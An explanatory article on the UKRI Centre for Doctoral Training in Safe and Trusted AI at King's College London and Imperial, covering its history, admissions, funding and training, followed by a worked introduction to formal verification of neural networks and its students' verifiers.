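# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London

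## What is the centre, and what does it mean by safe, trusted and symbolic?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI is a four-year PhD programme in London. King's College London leads it, with Imperial College London as its partner, and each student registers at the university that employs their main supervisor. The students work on methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and trustworthy. The centre emphasises symbolic AI, meaning systems that represent knowledge in an explicit language, such as logic, and reason over it. UKRI stands for UK Research and Innovation, the public body that brings together Britain's seven research councils. UKRI funded five yearly intakes, from 2019 to 2023, and later entrants have had other funding.

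### The 2019 award

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a British way of organising PhDs. It admits students in yearly cohorts and trains each cohort together while its members pursue separate research projects. In the older arrangement, a student joins a supervisor and works more or less alone. In a call for proposals, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC, 2018), one of the councils inside UKRI, asked each centre to support at least 50 students over five cohorts, draw on 20 to 40 supervisors, and give students assessed coursework as well as an original thesis project. It also wanted training in responsible innovation and some way for students with other funding to join in. The AI centres applied through a separate UKRI call that year, so these figures did not bind the London centre, but its plan has a similar structure.

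King's College London announced the award on 21 February 2019. According to its *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), the centre would belong to the Department of Informatics, take its first cohort that September and admit around 65 students over five years.

The £100 million in that title covered sixteen centres at 14 universities. In *How we work in artificial intelligence*, UKRI lists a further £78 million from project partners and £23 million from the universities, and expects the centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years. The London centre accounts for about one in fifteen of those students. Many of the other centres apply AI to a particular field, such as medical diagnosis, music or environmental risk. Only the University of Bath's centre, "Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI", has a similar theme in its name.

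Michael Luck, a computer scientist who was also dean of the natural and mathematical sciences faculty at King's, was the founding Director, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial was the founding Deputy Director. The centre's *People* page lists Natalia Criado, Daniele Magazzeni, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni as founding co-Directors who have since left the leadership team. Elizabeth Black of King's, the founding co-Director responsible for the training programme, has led the centre since April 2023. She took over when Luck was about to leave for the University of Sussex and Lomuscio also stepped down, as the centre reported in *Changes to the STAI CDT leadership team* (2023). Alessandra Russo, a professor of applied computational logic at Imperial, became Deputy Director at the same time. Francesco Belardinelli, also at Imperial, now holds that post.

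These people's research explains a good deal about the centre's outlook. Lomuscio writes in a King's College London staff profile, *Professor Alessio Lomuscio*, that the Imperial group develops methods for formally verifying autonomous systems, which means proving mathematically that a system has some stated property. Black studies how software agents argue with each other, and wrote a doctoral thesis on dialogues in which agents investigate a question by exchanging arguments. Belardinelli works on logic-based languages for AI and on safety in systems that learn by trial and error, according to the centre's profile *Dr Francesco Belardinelli*. All three come from the part of computer science that describes things in formal languages and then reasons about them.

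### "Safe" and "trusted"

The 2019 announcement defined a system as safe if people could give some assurance about how it behaves. An early overview, King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, narrowed this slightly to "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and the centre has kept that wording since.

Safety in this sense depends on both what a system does and what people can show about it. A self-driving car that never hits anybody isn't yet safe by this definition if its makers have no grounds for saying it never will. According to the overview, existing AI such as self-driving cars and image recognition may be unsafe "because of the lack of assurance over their behaviour".

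"Some" assurance could mean a mathematical proof or a week of testing, which gives much less. In King's College London's *Reimagining AI Futures*, Black sets a stricter standard, asking for "formal, technical guarantees" that a system will behave as intended and won't violate any safety constraints. Both standards require a precise statement of what the system should do, which computer scientists call a specification. A proof shows only that the system meets its specification, so an error in the specification weakens the assurance the proof gives.

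The definition of trust has changed more. In February 2019, "trusted" meant that people can have confidence in a system's decisions and in the reasons for them. The early overview refers to the average user instead of "people", and to confidence in "the system and its decision making". The centre's recruitment notice, which Meroño Peñuela (2021) posted to a mailing list on 9 November 2021, still used that wording. The next notice, from Meroño Peñuela (2022) on 6 May, describes a system as trustworthy "if we have well-placed confidence in its decision making". The centre's website now combines the two wordings, so that the average user must be able to have well-placed confidence.

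The edit is small, but it changes which systems meet the definition. If a lender's software gives every rejected customer a fluent, reassuring but false reason, and the customers believe it, the software meets the old definition of trusted but not the new one. The new definition is also harder to test against. A questionnaire can show whether users are confident, but establishing whether they *should* be takes separate evidence about the system. The assurance that makes a system safe is an obvious candidate.

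Black takes the idea further. She wants people to know when an AI system is making a decision about them, and to get explanations that work for "people from all walks of life". She also wants confidence that the system will benefit society without adding to existing inequalities. No proof about a program could establish its effect on society, which is presumably why the centre trains its students in law and ethics as well as logic.

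### One loan, decided two ways

Black divides AI into two main types, symbolic and data-driven. Data-driven AI, such as neural networks, learns patterns or behaviour from data. It includes ChatGPT and most other AI systems in the news. Black gives whether someone gets a mortgage as an example of a decision that AI now makes about people, and a simplified loan decision shows the difference between the two types fairly well.

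Suppose a lender writes three conditions into a program. It approves a loan if the applicant earns at least £30,000, owes no more than 40% of that income, and has not defaulted in the past six years. This is a very small symbolic system. Anybody can find the reason for a decision by reading the conditions. For example, the program refuses an applicant who earns £35,000 and owes £16,000 because the cap at that income is £14,000, and paying off £2,000 would change the decision.

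The lender can also use formal verification to prove that a property holds for every possible applicant, including those nobody has thought of testing. A simple example is the property that a rise in income, with everything else the same, never turns an approval into a refusal. This holds because higher income can only help with the first condition, raises the debt cap in the second and does not affect the third.

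Now suppose the lender uses a neural network instead. A network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, or weights, and a training procedure tunes the weights until the formula's outputs match the records of past loans. Real networks have anywhere from thousands of weights to many billions, but a toy one is enough to show the trouble. Let $i$ be income and $d$ be debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and suppose training has produced the score

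$$s = i - 2\max(0,\; i + d - 5)$$

with approval whenever $s$ is at least 2. An applicant who owes £10,000 gets approval at every income from £20,000 to £60,000. Someone who tested the network on a few hundred such applicants in that range would see nothing odd. At £70,000 the score falls to 1 and the network refuses, so a pay rise has cost the applicant the loan.

A careful reader can spot the fault in a formula this short, but not in a network with a million weights, because even though every weight can be inspected, no single one stands for "income must not count against you". Testing is still easy and may reveal a fault, but it can't rule faults out unless the tester tries every possible input. Explaining a decision is also hard, because the literal answer to "why was I refused?" is the entire calculation. Black calls such systems "black-box" and points out that they also reproduce any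 bias in their training data. If the lender's staff used to turn down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the network will probably learn to do it too.

Her account overstates the contrast in one respect. She describes black-box systems as ones whose behaviour people can't verify, but proofs about neural networks exist, and Lomuscio's profile includes the verification of systems built by machine learning among the Imperial group's topics. These proofs are much harder to get than the one about the three loan rules, and they get harder as the network grows.

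Written rules also have weaknesses. The proof about income doesn't establish that 40% is a sensible cap, or that the income on the form is true. A lender can write prejudice into a rule as easily as a network can absorb it from data, although a reader is more likely to find it in the rule. For many tasks, such as picking out a pedestrian from the pixels of a photograph, nobody knows how to write reliable rules, which is a large part of why data-driven methods took over. Black prefers hybrids of the two approaches. In the loan case, a network might estimate the risk of default while written rules determine what the lender may do with the estimate.

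### The six research areas

King's named six core areas of research in 2019, and the list on the centre's *PhD programme* page is still nearly the same. The first is verification and testing, which aims to provide guarantees about behaviour, by proofs like the one above or, where a proof is out of reach, by a systematic search for failures. Logic provides the languages people use to write knowledge down and the procedures a program uses to draw conclusions from it. King's wants these to be "efficient and expressive", but a more expressive language generally makes reasoning slower.

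A planning program takes a description of the starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it brings about. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Each action's conditions are met when its turn comes, so the finished plan is what King's calls "correct by construction". This holds only if the description matches the world.

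Argumentation and dialogue, Black's field, treats reasons as arguments that can attack one another. "This applicant owes too much" supports refusing the loan. "Half of that debt is a student loan, which the lender's policy exempts" attacks the first argument, and the case for refusal fails unless another argument defeats the second. A program that reasons this way can show the exchange to the applicant as its explanation, and the applicant can respond with a further argument.

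The area called norms and provenance covers two subjects. Norms are explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions that guide what software agents do inside an organisation. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to them on the way. A lender would need this record to trace a wrongly refused loan back to a faulty credit file. The sixth area, human-oriented AI, deals with how people and machines collaborate and communicate. It is probably the area least tied to symbolic methods, though it is clearly relevant to trust.

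### The founding claim

King's used the term "model-based AI" throughout its 2019 announcement, which does not contain the word "symbolic". The November 2021 recruitment notice still used "model-based", but the May 2022 notice used "symbolic". In the same six months, "confidence" was changed to "well-placed confidence". Both "model-based" and "symbolic" were defined as describing techniques that provide "an explicit language for representing, analysing and reasoning about systems and their behaviours". The centre probably switched terms because most people had come to understand "model" as a trained neural network, which is nearly the opposite of what the centre meant. The old term still appears in places, including the current list of training activities and Black's staff profile at King's.

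The centre has interpreted "symbolic" broadly. On its *Apply Now* page from the 2024 admissions round, it welcomes proposals that use machine learning as long as they explain clearly what their symbolic components are and how these make the AI safer, and adds that "Some machine learning can also be symbolic!" The projects it offered that year included one on verifying autonomous agents, which is well within the centre's founding tradition, but also one on visualising the inner workings of large language models and another on robotics and social justice.

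King's linked safety and trust to symbolic AI in its 2019 announcement, and the centre still repeats the claim almost word for word. King's said that people can verify explicit models and can therefore guarantee that solutions based on them are "safe and correct". It also said that such models can give explanations that humans understand and can support people in working with AI, which it called "key for developing trust in a system".

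King's offered this as the premise of the programme and gave no evidence for it in the announcement. Either half can hold without the other, since a system might come with a proof and still baffle its users, or might give clear reasons for behaviour that nobody has verified. The guarantee in the first half covers only the explicit model and what follows from it. In the loan example, the three rules are the whole system. For a large neural network, somebody first has to build an explicit model of the network, or of the limits within which it may act, and the guarantee applies to the network itself only if that model is accurate enough.

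## How are its students chosen, funded and trained?

The centre applies its founding claim to admissions by requiring machine-learning proposals to name their symbolic components. Its 2024 application page gives the most detailed account of admissions. The last centrally funded cohort had started by then, but one of the page's answers to common questions dates from July 2021, so earlier applicants probably went through much the same process.

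### From application to thesis

In 2024 an applicant could rank up to three projects from a list of more than 20, or propose a new one. The centre was offering at least four places, so most of the listed projects were likely to go without a student. Applicants wrote a single proposal of three to four pages on their first choice, covering the problems they wanted to work on, what existing research had left open, and how they might start. The supervisor of an applicant's lower-ranked project could use this proposal to judge the applicant's thinking, and ask for another one about that project.

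The centre normally expects applicants to have a first-class degree in computer science or a related subject, such as mathematics or physics. It doesn't require programming skills or published papers, but applicants must show they can cope with the technical work. They can add a page about circumstances that held back their studies, such as serious illness, caring for a relative or growing up in care, which the admissions panel takes into account.

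Interviews last up to an hour. The project's supervisors and a panel of other academics may ask the candidate to review a paper, give a presentation or take a technical test. They also ask how well the candidate would suit training in a cohort. Successful candidates receive an offer of funding from the centre and an offer of a place from the lead supervisor's university, which will award the degree. They must accept both.

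One of the 2024 projects illustrates the rule about symbolic components. Its supervisors proposed generating text with a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, together with a knowledge graph reasoner. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Bush House is in London" and "London is in England". The reasoner can infer from these that Bush House is in England. The centre lists Katharine Sparks among its 2024–25 entrants, with a project that combines the same two components. Sparks's reason for combining them is that language models write fluently but cannot guarantee consistency because they are probabilistic. The reasoner is presumably meant to provide that guarantee.

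Other entrants from that year fit the rule less obviously. Israel Mason-Williams studies neural networks partly through mechanistic interpretability, working out what computations happen inside a trained network. Mingrui Ye applies language models to marking and grammar correction. The rule looks looser in practice than on the application page, although their projects may have symbolic parts that a short profile leaves out, or their funding may have come with different conditions.

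Students can change their research direction after they start if their supervisors agree and the work stays within the centre's research areas. They are funded for four years. According to STAI CDT, Patrick Henriksen, who joined in 2019, had defended the centre's first thesis by the end of 2023.

### Money and time

For 2024–25 the centre expected to pay a tax-free stipend of £21,237, which was the national UKRI rate plus £2,000 for living in London. One place, which EPSRC and the telecoms company BT funded jointly, paid another £2,000 and included a work placement at BT. All the studentships also covered tuition fees and an allowance, likely to be at least £2,500 a year, for conferences, equipment and extra training. In response to a question on its application page, the centre doesn't directly say whether this is enough to live on in London, but says that the stipend is comparable to others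 in the city and that some students earn extra by teaching. UKRI recommends that the students it funds do no more than six hours of paid work a week.

International students can get the same full award, which covers their higher tuition fees but not visa fees or the healthcare surcharge that migrants pay. They can make up no more than 30% of a cohort, which would be four people in a cohort of 14. The BT place was open only to home students.

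The centre designed its part-time option for people with caring responsibilities, a disability or a chronic illness, not for people who want to keep a full-time job. Part-time students must spend at least half of a full-time week on the PhD and attend all the compulsory training, even when it falls outside their usual hours. This includes a summer school that takes three or four full days. Because students train together, part-time students have less choice over when they work than they would on an ordinary part-time PhD.

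### The shared training

STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020) gives the clearest account of a first year. In the autumn, the new students had training in equality and diversity, a five-part series on model-based (symbolic) techniques, and an introduction to a group project that ran into 2021. In the second semester, they read and discussed papers in a journal club and began training in responsible research and innovation with Christine Aicardi.

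Five sessions would hardly be enough to train a physics graduate in logic. The centre also requires every student to take a set of core modules, and students can choose others at King's or Imperial after discussing them with their supervisors. The rest of the programme includes the philosophy and ethics of AI, public engagement, and what the centre calls "entrepreneurial mindset training".

Responsible research and innovation means anticipating a technology's effects on society and involving the people it affects while there is still time to change it. In the earlier loan example, a researcher might talk to debt advisers and rejected applicants before anyone chose a 40% cap.

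For the group project, students work on a problem from one of the centre's industrial partners. The first cohort worked with Royal Mail to investigate how AI and telemetry data (measurements that equipment sends back automatically) could make its automation more trustworthy. The centre also runs a hackathon, and its partners help set the challenges. Both activities were planned for the 2022 entrants, according to STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022).

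A year later, new students heard instead about a "creativity sandpit". In a research sandpit, people who may not have worked together before spend a few days turning a broad problem into project proposals. STAI CDT (2026) describes one on AI safety in the communications sector, which second- and third-year students attended from 28 to 30 April 2026. Experts first explained where research was lacking and what problems the sector faced. The students formed their own teams, spent two days designing projects and pitched them to judges, including a representative of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

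Several teams worked on protecting vulnerable people, especially the young, from harm connected with chatbots, or on the "filter bubbles" that form when algorithms keep showing people more of what they already like. Another team worked on a more technical problem, the loss of safeguards when an AI model is compressed. Developers usually have to compress a model to fit it onto a phone, for example by storing each weight less precisely. The smaller model may answer ordinary questions just as well but lose some of the original's safeguards, so any assurance the developers had about the original no longer covers the model people use. This proposal comes close to the centre's own definition of safety, though the sandpit produced only proposals, not results.

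The summer school is the part of the training most open to outsiders. It took place online from 12 to 14 July 2021 because of the pandemic. In *Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence 2021*, Miles (2021), who attended as a student from another doctoral centre, describes tutorials by academics and a session by BT staff on uses of AI in industry. The next school, in July 2023, was in person at Imperial and had six invited talks, on subjects including how AI agents can cooperate. By July 2025 the school had over 60 participants from Britain and abroad.

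The centre also holds a retreat every summer. The first, held online in July 2020, included student presentations and a consultation about how the opening year had gone. The retreat drew 41 students in 2023 and 52 in 2024. Students run some of the sessions. In 2024, for example, Peter Tisnikar and Lennart Wachowiak led a workshop on using large language models to make decisions.

The July 2026 retreat at Cumberland Lodge was mostly about careers. STAI CDT (2026) reports sessions on writing CVs, a talk by a formal-methods team from the chip designer Arm, and a panel of former students. Three PhD students, Ma'ayan Armony, Oliver Bloodworth and Irem Yoldas, led a discussion of whether tools for AI safety and fairness can ever be objective. The retreat also included a contest to move an object across a space using scrap materials and momentum alone.

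It is hard to tell how much all this improves students' research. Most of the praise for it comes from students quoted on the centre's own website. Joint papers are better evidence, particularly when the students' own projects have little in common. In 2021, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli joined to work on philosophical debates, Benedikt Brückner on the verification of neural networks and Luke Thorburn on online recommendation systems. In 2023 they presented a joint paper on the ethics of influence. They might have met without the centre, but this would have been less likely because they were in separate research groups at two universities.

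Students also practise engaging with the public. Alex Goodall and Omar Adalat helped run an exhibit at the Great Exhibition Road Festival in 2026 about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (STAI CDT, 2026). Visitors picked Pac-Man or a driving simulator and answered a quiz to adjust how the program trained.

### What the industrial partners contribute

The partners helped design the programme. They also set problems for group projects and hackathons, sponsor some students, teach some of the training and offer placements. The centre advertises placements but doesn't guarantee internships, and most of the longer placements in its news reports have been outside industry. Mackenzie Jorgensen spent six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Others, including Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller in 2023–24, had placements at the Alan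 Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Partners have committed over £1 million, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*. At the 2024 rate, £1 million would cover four years of stipends, excluding fees, for nearly 12 students. UKRI reports £78 million from partners across all sixteen centres, an average of nearly £5 million each, so the London centre seems to have raised less than most. The comparison may be unfair, since £1 million is only a minimum and such pledges often include staff time and equipment as well as money.

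Companies also come to look at the research and possible recruits. STAI CDT (2026) reports that more than 200 "industry partners" attended its annual showcase on 10 June 2026. The centre shared the event with the Department of Informatics at King's, so many of them may not have come specifically for the centre, and probably few funded or trained students.

Second- and third-year students presented posters and live demonstrations. Visitors voted to give the best poster prize to Akchunya Chanchal for a study of how image-recognition systems make decisions. Chanchal and co-authors found that some of the most accurate systems made decisions more rigidly or narrowly than others, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy could pick the wrong one. Chanchal said explaining the work to business visitors as well as technical ones "forced me to think more broadly" about how to communicate it.

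### How many students joined

The 2019 plan was for around 65 students over five intakes, or about 13 a year. The early cohorts were smaller. Eleven students started in October 2020, and STAI CDT has profiles of at least ten who started in 2021. Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 funded places for 2022, and 14 students started. Another 20 joined in October 2023, according to STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023).

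The centre didn't explain why the last cohort was so much larger. Money left over from the smaller years may have paid for extra places. The total may also include students funded from elsewhere, whom the centre calls aligned students (a term unrelated to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). At least seven members of the 2019 cohort appear by name in the centre's news, which brings the five intakes to 62 or more. The centre therefore came close to its target and may well have reached it.

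### The renewal bid

The centre's leaders had bid for a successor centre before the fifth cohort arrived. After panel meetings on 25 and 26 April 2023, UKRI invited 32 groups to turn their outline bids for new AI centres into full proposals. One of these bids was for a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence, or STaR-AI (UKRI, 2023). Elizabeth Black led the bid, with five colleagues from King's and three from Imperial.

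The team kept the emphasis on symbolic AI but argued for it more cautiously than King's had in 2019. It described symbolic AI as "more easily supporting explanations, verification and guarantees", rather than promising guarantees outright, and said data-driven systems tend to be harder to explain and analyse. A difference of degree is much easier to defend, because proofs about neural networks exist. The team also called symbolic methods "complementary" to data-driven ones, and argued that Britain needed people with symbolic skills because data-driven AI had become so popular.

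Students would have learned both kinds of AI and how to combine them in hybrid systems, so that each made up for the other's weaknesses. The hybrid loan decision, in which written rules act on a network's estimate of risk, shows a limit of this approach. If the network puts the risk at 2% when it is really 20%, even correct rules will act on the wrong number. Verifying the symbolic part of a hybrid gives assurance about the whole system only if the property being verified doesn't depend on the network being right.

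The team added the word "responsible" to the name, using it for AI whose developers anticipate and control its possible effects, with input from people with different perspectives. They planned to teach social science, law and philosophy alongside the technical subjects, and to give each student supervisors from several disciplines. Personal training plans would have allowed them to admit students without a background in computer science. The team also broadened its definition of trust to require well-placed confidence that AI decisions "uphold societal values".

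UKRI funded 12 centres in October 2023. They included the University of York's SAINTS centre, on the safety of autonomous systems, but not STaR-AI. The theme was also more common than it had been in 2019. Five other outlines on UKRI's 2023 list had safety, dependability, trustworthiness or responsibility in their titles.

### Students after 2023

Without a new central grant, the centre has continued through aligned studentships, which are funded from other sources. Aligned students join the same cohort and training as other students, and the centre expects them to take part fully. All the places advertised in 2024 were aligned studentships at King's. However, the 12 people STAI CDT lists as 2024–25 entrants include some at Imperial, so there must have been other routes in.

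In 2025 the centre advertised a single place, starting that June, attached to a project called Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). The project, which Black and the King's professor Elena Simperl helped to set up, aims to let regulators and ordinary users take part in checking AI systems for harm. The student would study AI assistants that help people write articles. People who needed an ATAS certificate, the government clearance that some foreign students need to study sensitive technical subjects, could not apply.

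This way of funding students probably affects what they study. With a central grant, a centre can choose projects around its own theme, but money from a research project is already tied to a subject. Among the students STAI CDT has recently profiled, Ina Kaleva is researching teenagers' privacy when they use chatbots, and Dariana Dorin is designing AI tools for the mental health of young people and families. Both subjects clearly involve safety and trust, but their connection to logic is less clear. Omar Adalat's project is closer to the original idea. It uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, to keep a learning program from taking unsafe actions.

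Aligned students make up a growing share of the centre. The second-years at the April 2026 sandpit had joined after the last central intake, and all three students who led the discussion of objectivity at that summer's retreat were aligned. The 2023 entrants' four years end in autumn 2027. After that, nearly all students will have funding from elsewhere unless the centre gets another central grant.

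King's has reused the name of the unsuccessful bid. Its King's Prize Doctoral Programme in STaR-AI involves the Dickson Poon School of Law as well as the Departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities. King's says the programme builds on the success of the earlier centre. Like the bid, it welcomes applicants from many disciplines and gives them supervisors from more than one. Some projects are technical, such as new ways to verify that an AI system is safe, while others study the effects of AI on work or how people and AI systems can collaborate. King's runs the programme alone, without Imperial, and does not mention symbolic AI when describing it.

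## How does the verification of neural networks work, and how far does it scale?

Verification is first on the centre's list of research areas, and several of its students have worked on proofs about neural networks, mostly in Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial. Neural networks are the hardest case for the centre's founding claim. King's argued in 2019 that people can verify explicit models, and a trained network isn't an explicit model of anything. It is still a formula, though, so it is possible to prove things about it.

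### Local robustness

An image classifier takes a picture $x$, which is a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Attackers can often change that answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The property that rules this out is local robustness. Suppose the network puts $x$ in class $c$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest permitted change to any pixel. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

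$$f_c(x') > f_t(x') \quad \text{for every other class } t \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

Robustness means that no permitted change to the picture changes the network's answer. This applies to one picture at a time, so a network can be robust on one photograph of a stop sign but not on another. Robustness doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, so researchers usually start with pictures that the network classifies correctly.

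Testing can't establish local robustness because there are too many images to try. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard dataset for these experiments, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay as it is or become one shade lighter or darker, a single digit has $3^{784}$ permitted versions, or about $10^{374}$. A tester who tried a billion of them without finding an error would have checked only a negligible fraction.

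Attack programs do better than random testing because they calculate how each pixel affects the scores and use this to search for a wrong answer. One wrong answer shows that the network isn't robust at that picture, but a failed attack may have missed an error.

### A proof by hand

A very small network is enough to show how a proof works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and computes

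$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$, which appeared in the toy loan network, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When its input is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero; otherwise it is active and outputs its input unchanged. Suppose we want to prove that $y \le 2.5$ for all permitted inputs. In a classifier, $y$ might be a wrong class's score minus the right one's, and the property would be that $y$ stays below zero.

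The crudest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 2 at the same time, which can't happen because $h_1$ is 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ is 2 only when $x_2 = -1$.

It is better to carry formulas forward instead of ranges. When $z$ is between −2 and 2, the graph of $\max(0, z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2 + 1$, which joins its two ends. (For a general range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the line is $u(z - l)/(u - l)$.) Putting the line in place of each ReLU gives

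$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The bound is tighter because $x_2$ cancels out. Researchers call this step relaxation because it replaces the exact function with a looser one that is easier to reason about. The relaxed network can produce every output of the real one and some others, so if it satisfies the property, the real network does too. If the relaxed network violates the property, the real one may still satisfy it. Here the relaxed bound reaches 3 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, but the real network's output there is 2, so this input is a spurious counterexample.

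A ReLU is linear on each side of its bend, so it needs no relaxation once its input is restricted to one side. The verifier can therefore split the problem into cases, starting with $h_1$.

- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$. The straight line for $h_2$ gives $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$, which proves the property in this case.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The same line for $h_2$ now gives only $y \le 3$, so the verifier has to split $h_2$ as well. With $h_2$ active, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. With $h_2$ inactive, $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.

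So $y$ is never more than 2, and the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but the verifier needed only three cases because the bound proved the property for one half of the problem without a second split. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) set out the general framework, which includes the leading methods of the time as special cases.

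Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that given enough time it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. In the worst case, though, a network with $N$ units needs $2^N$ cases, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. Much of the research on verification is about avoiding that worst case, either with tighter bounds, which settle cases sooner, or by choosing better units to split.

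### Henriksen's verifiers

Patrick Henriksen, from the first cohort, worked on both. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) presented a verifier called VeriNet. It carries formulas through the network much as in the example, then uses a standard solver to look for an input that would break the property in the relaxed network. If there is none, the proof is finished. Otherwise VeriNet runs the input through the real network. If the input does not break the property there, VeriNet searches nearby for one that does, using the same kind of steering as an attack program. It splits a unit only if this search fails, choosing the one whose relaxation seems to loosen the final bounds most.

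The search for real counterexamples made the largest difference. On three MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, VeriNet found every known counterexample in under a second, while Neurify, an earlier verifier, hit the one-hour time limit on several. When the network was robust and the proof needed splitting, VeriNet was usually about ten times faster.

Henriksen and Lomuscio also tried a much larger network, with 56,384 ReLUs, which they believed to be the largest that any complete method had verified. It classifies the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection. In the worst case, the number of branches would be almost 17,000 digits long. They tested 50 pictures at each size of permitted change, with these results:

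| Permitted change (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

VeriNet did well up to ε = 0.2 and proved nothing at ε = 0.5. The paper appears to measure ε on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If so, every proof in the table concerns changes of at most a fifth of one step, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store. The results on a smaller MNIST network, with 4,804 ReLUs, matter more in practice. VeriNet proved robustness there for 42 of 50 digits at ε = 5, but for only one at ε = 10 and none at ε = 15.

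VeriNet's proofs also don't fully account for the small rounding errors that computers make in arithmetic. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore covers an idealised version of the network rather than the program that runs. Henriksen and Lomuscio knew of no case in which this had mattered for robustness.

The centre can't take all the credit for VeriNet. Henriksen (2019) submitted an MSc thesis with the same title at Imperial in September 2019, just as the first cohort was starting, so much of the method probably came before the PhD.

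The next verifier, *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021), clearly dates from the PhD years. It improved the choice of which unit to split. Splitting a unit removes that unit's relaxation, an effect VeriNet already took into account. It also narrows the ranges of units in later layers, which tightens their relaxations and leaves some with no need to be split. DEEPSPLIT estimates this indirect effect as well as the direct one.

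On a two-layer MNIST network, DEEPSPLIT solved 75 cases with an average of 8,643 branches. With the indirect effect switched off, it solved the same number but needed an average of 174,040 branches and took nearly 14 times as long. On a set of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, a slower verifier called ERAN proved 251 cases safe to DEEPSPLIT's 240, but DEEPSPLIT found 42 counterexamples to ERAN's three.

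Henriksen's thesis, "Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair" (STAI CDT, 2023), also proposed ways to train networks to withstand disturbances and a way to correct unwanted behaviour after training. These complement verification, because when a verifier finds a counterexample, the network still has to be fixed.

Another option is to design networks that are easier to verify. According to STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents paper, 'Verification-friendly Networks'* (2023), Henriksen and co-authors did this with small changes to the network's structure and training. As the paper's full title indicates, they advocate parametric ReLUs. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero for a negative input $z$, while a parametric one outputs $az$, where the slope $a$ is set during training. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, the bend is gentler, and the gap between the function and its straight-line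 bound is $1 - a$ times as large as for an ordinary ReLU. At $a = 0.5$, the gap is half as large. However, gentler bends also make the network closer to linear, which may limit what it can learn.

### Tighter bounds at a higher price

The straight-line relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it loses track of how units depend on one another. Benedikt Brückner, who joined the centre in 2021, worked on a method that keeps more of this information. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, started from an exact description of a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$:

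$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The last condition forces $h$ to be either 0 or $z$, and the other two determine which. But the last condition multiplies unknown quantities together, which makes the problem very hard to solve directly. Semidefinite programming instead treats each product as a new unknown and collects the products in matrices. A matrix of genuine products never has a negative eigenvalue, so the solver requires that each matrix has none. Some matrices meet this requirement without coming from genuine products, which causes the looseness. The advantage is that the matrices contain products of different units, so the solver can account for how the units vary together.

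Lan and colleagues added constraints that exclude more of the false matrices. They then applied branch and bound, branching by halving the range of whichever quantity behaves least like a genuine product, rather than by splitting a ReLU into active and inactive. They tested the method on 100 pictures per network. Three of the MNIST networks show the trade-off. The ceiling in the table is the share of pictures on which a standard attack found no error, and the times are averages per picture.

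| Hidden units | Ceiling | Straight-line relaxation | Lan and colleagues | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91% | 0% | 80% (1,379 s) | 78% (238 s) |
| 800 | 86% | 1% | 47% (625 s) | 69% (461 s) |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% | 93% (3,875 s) | 84% (190 s) |

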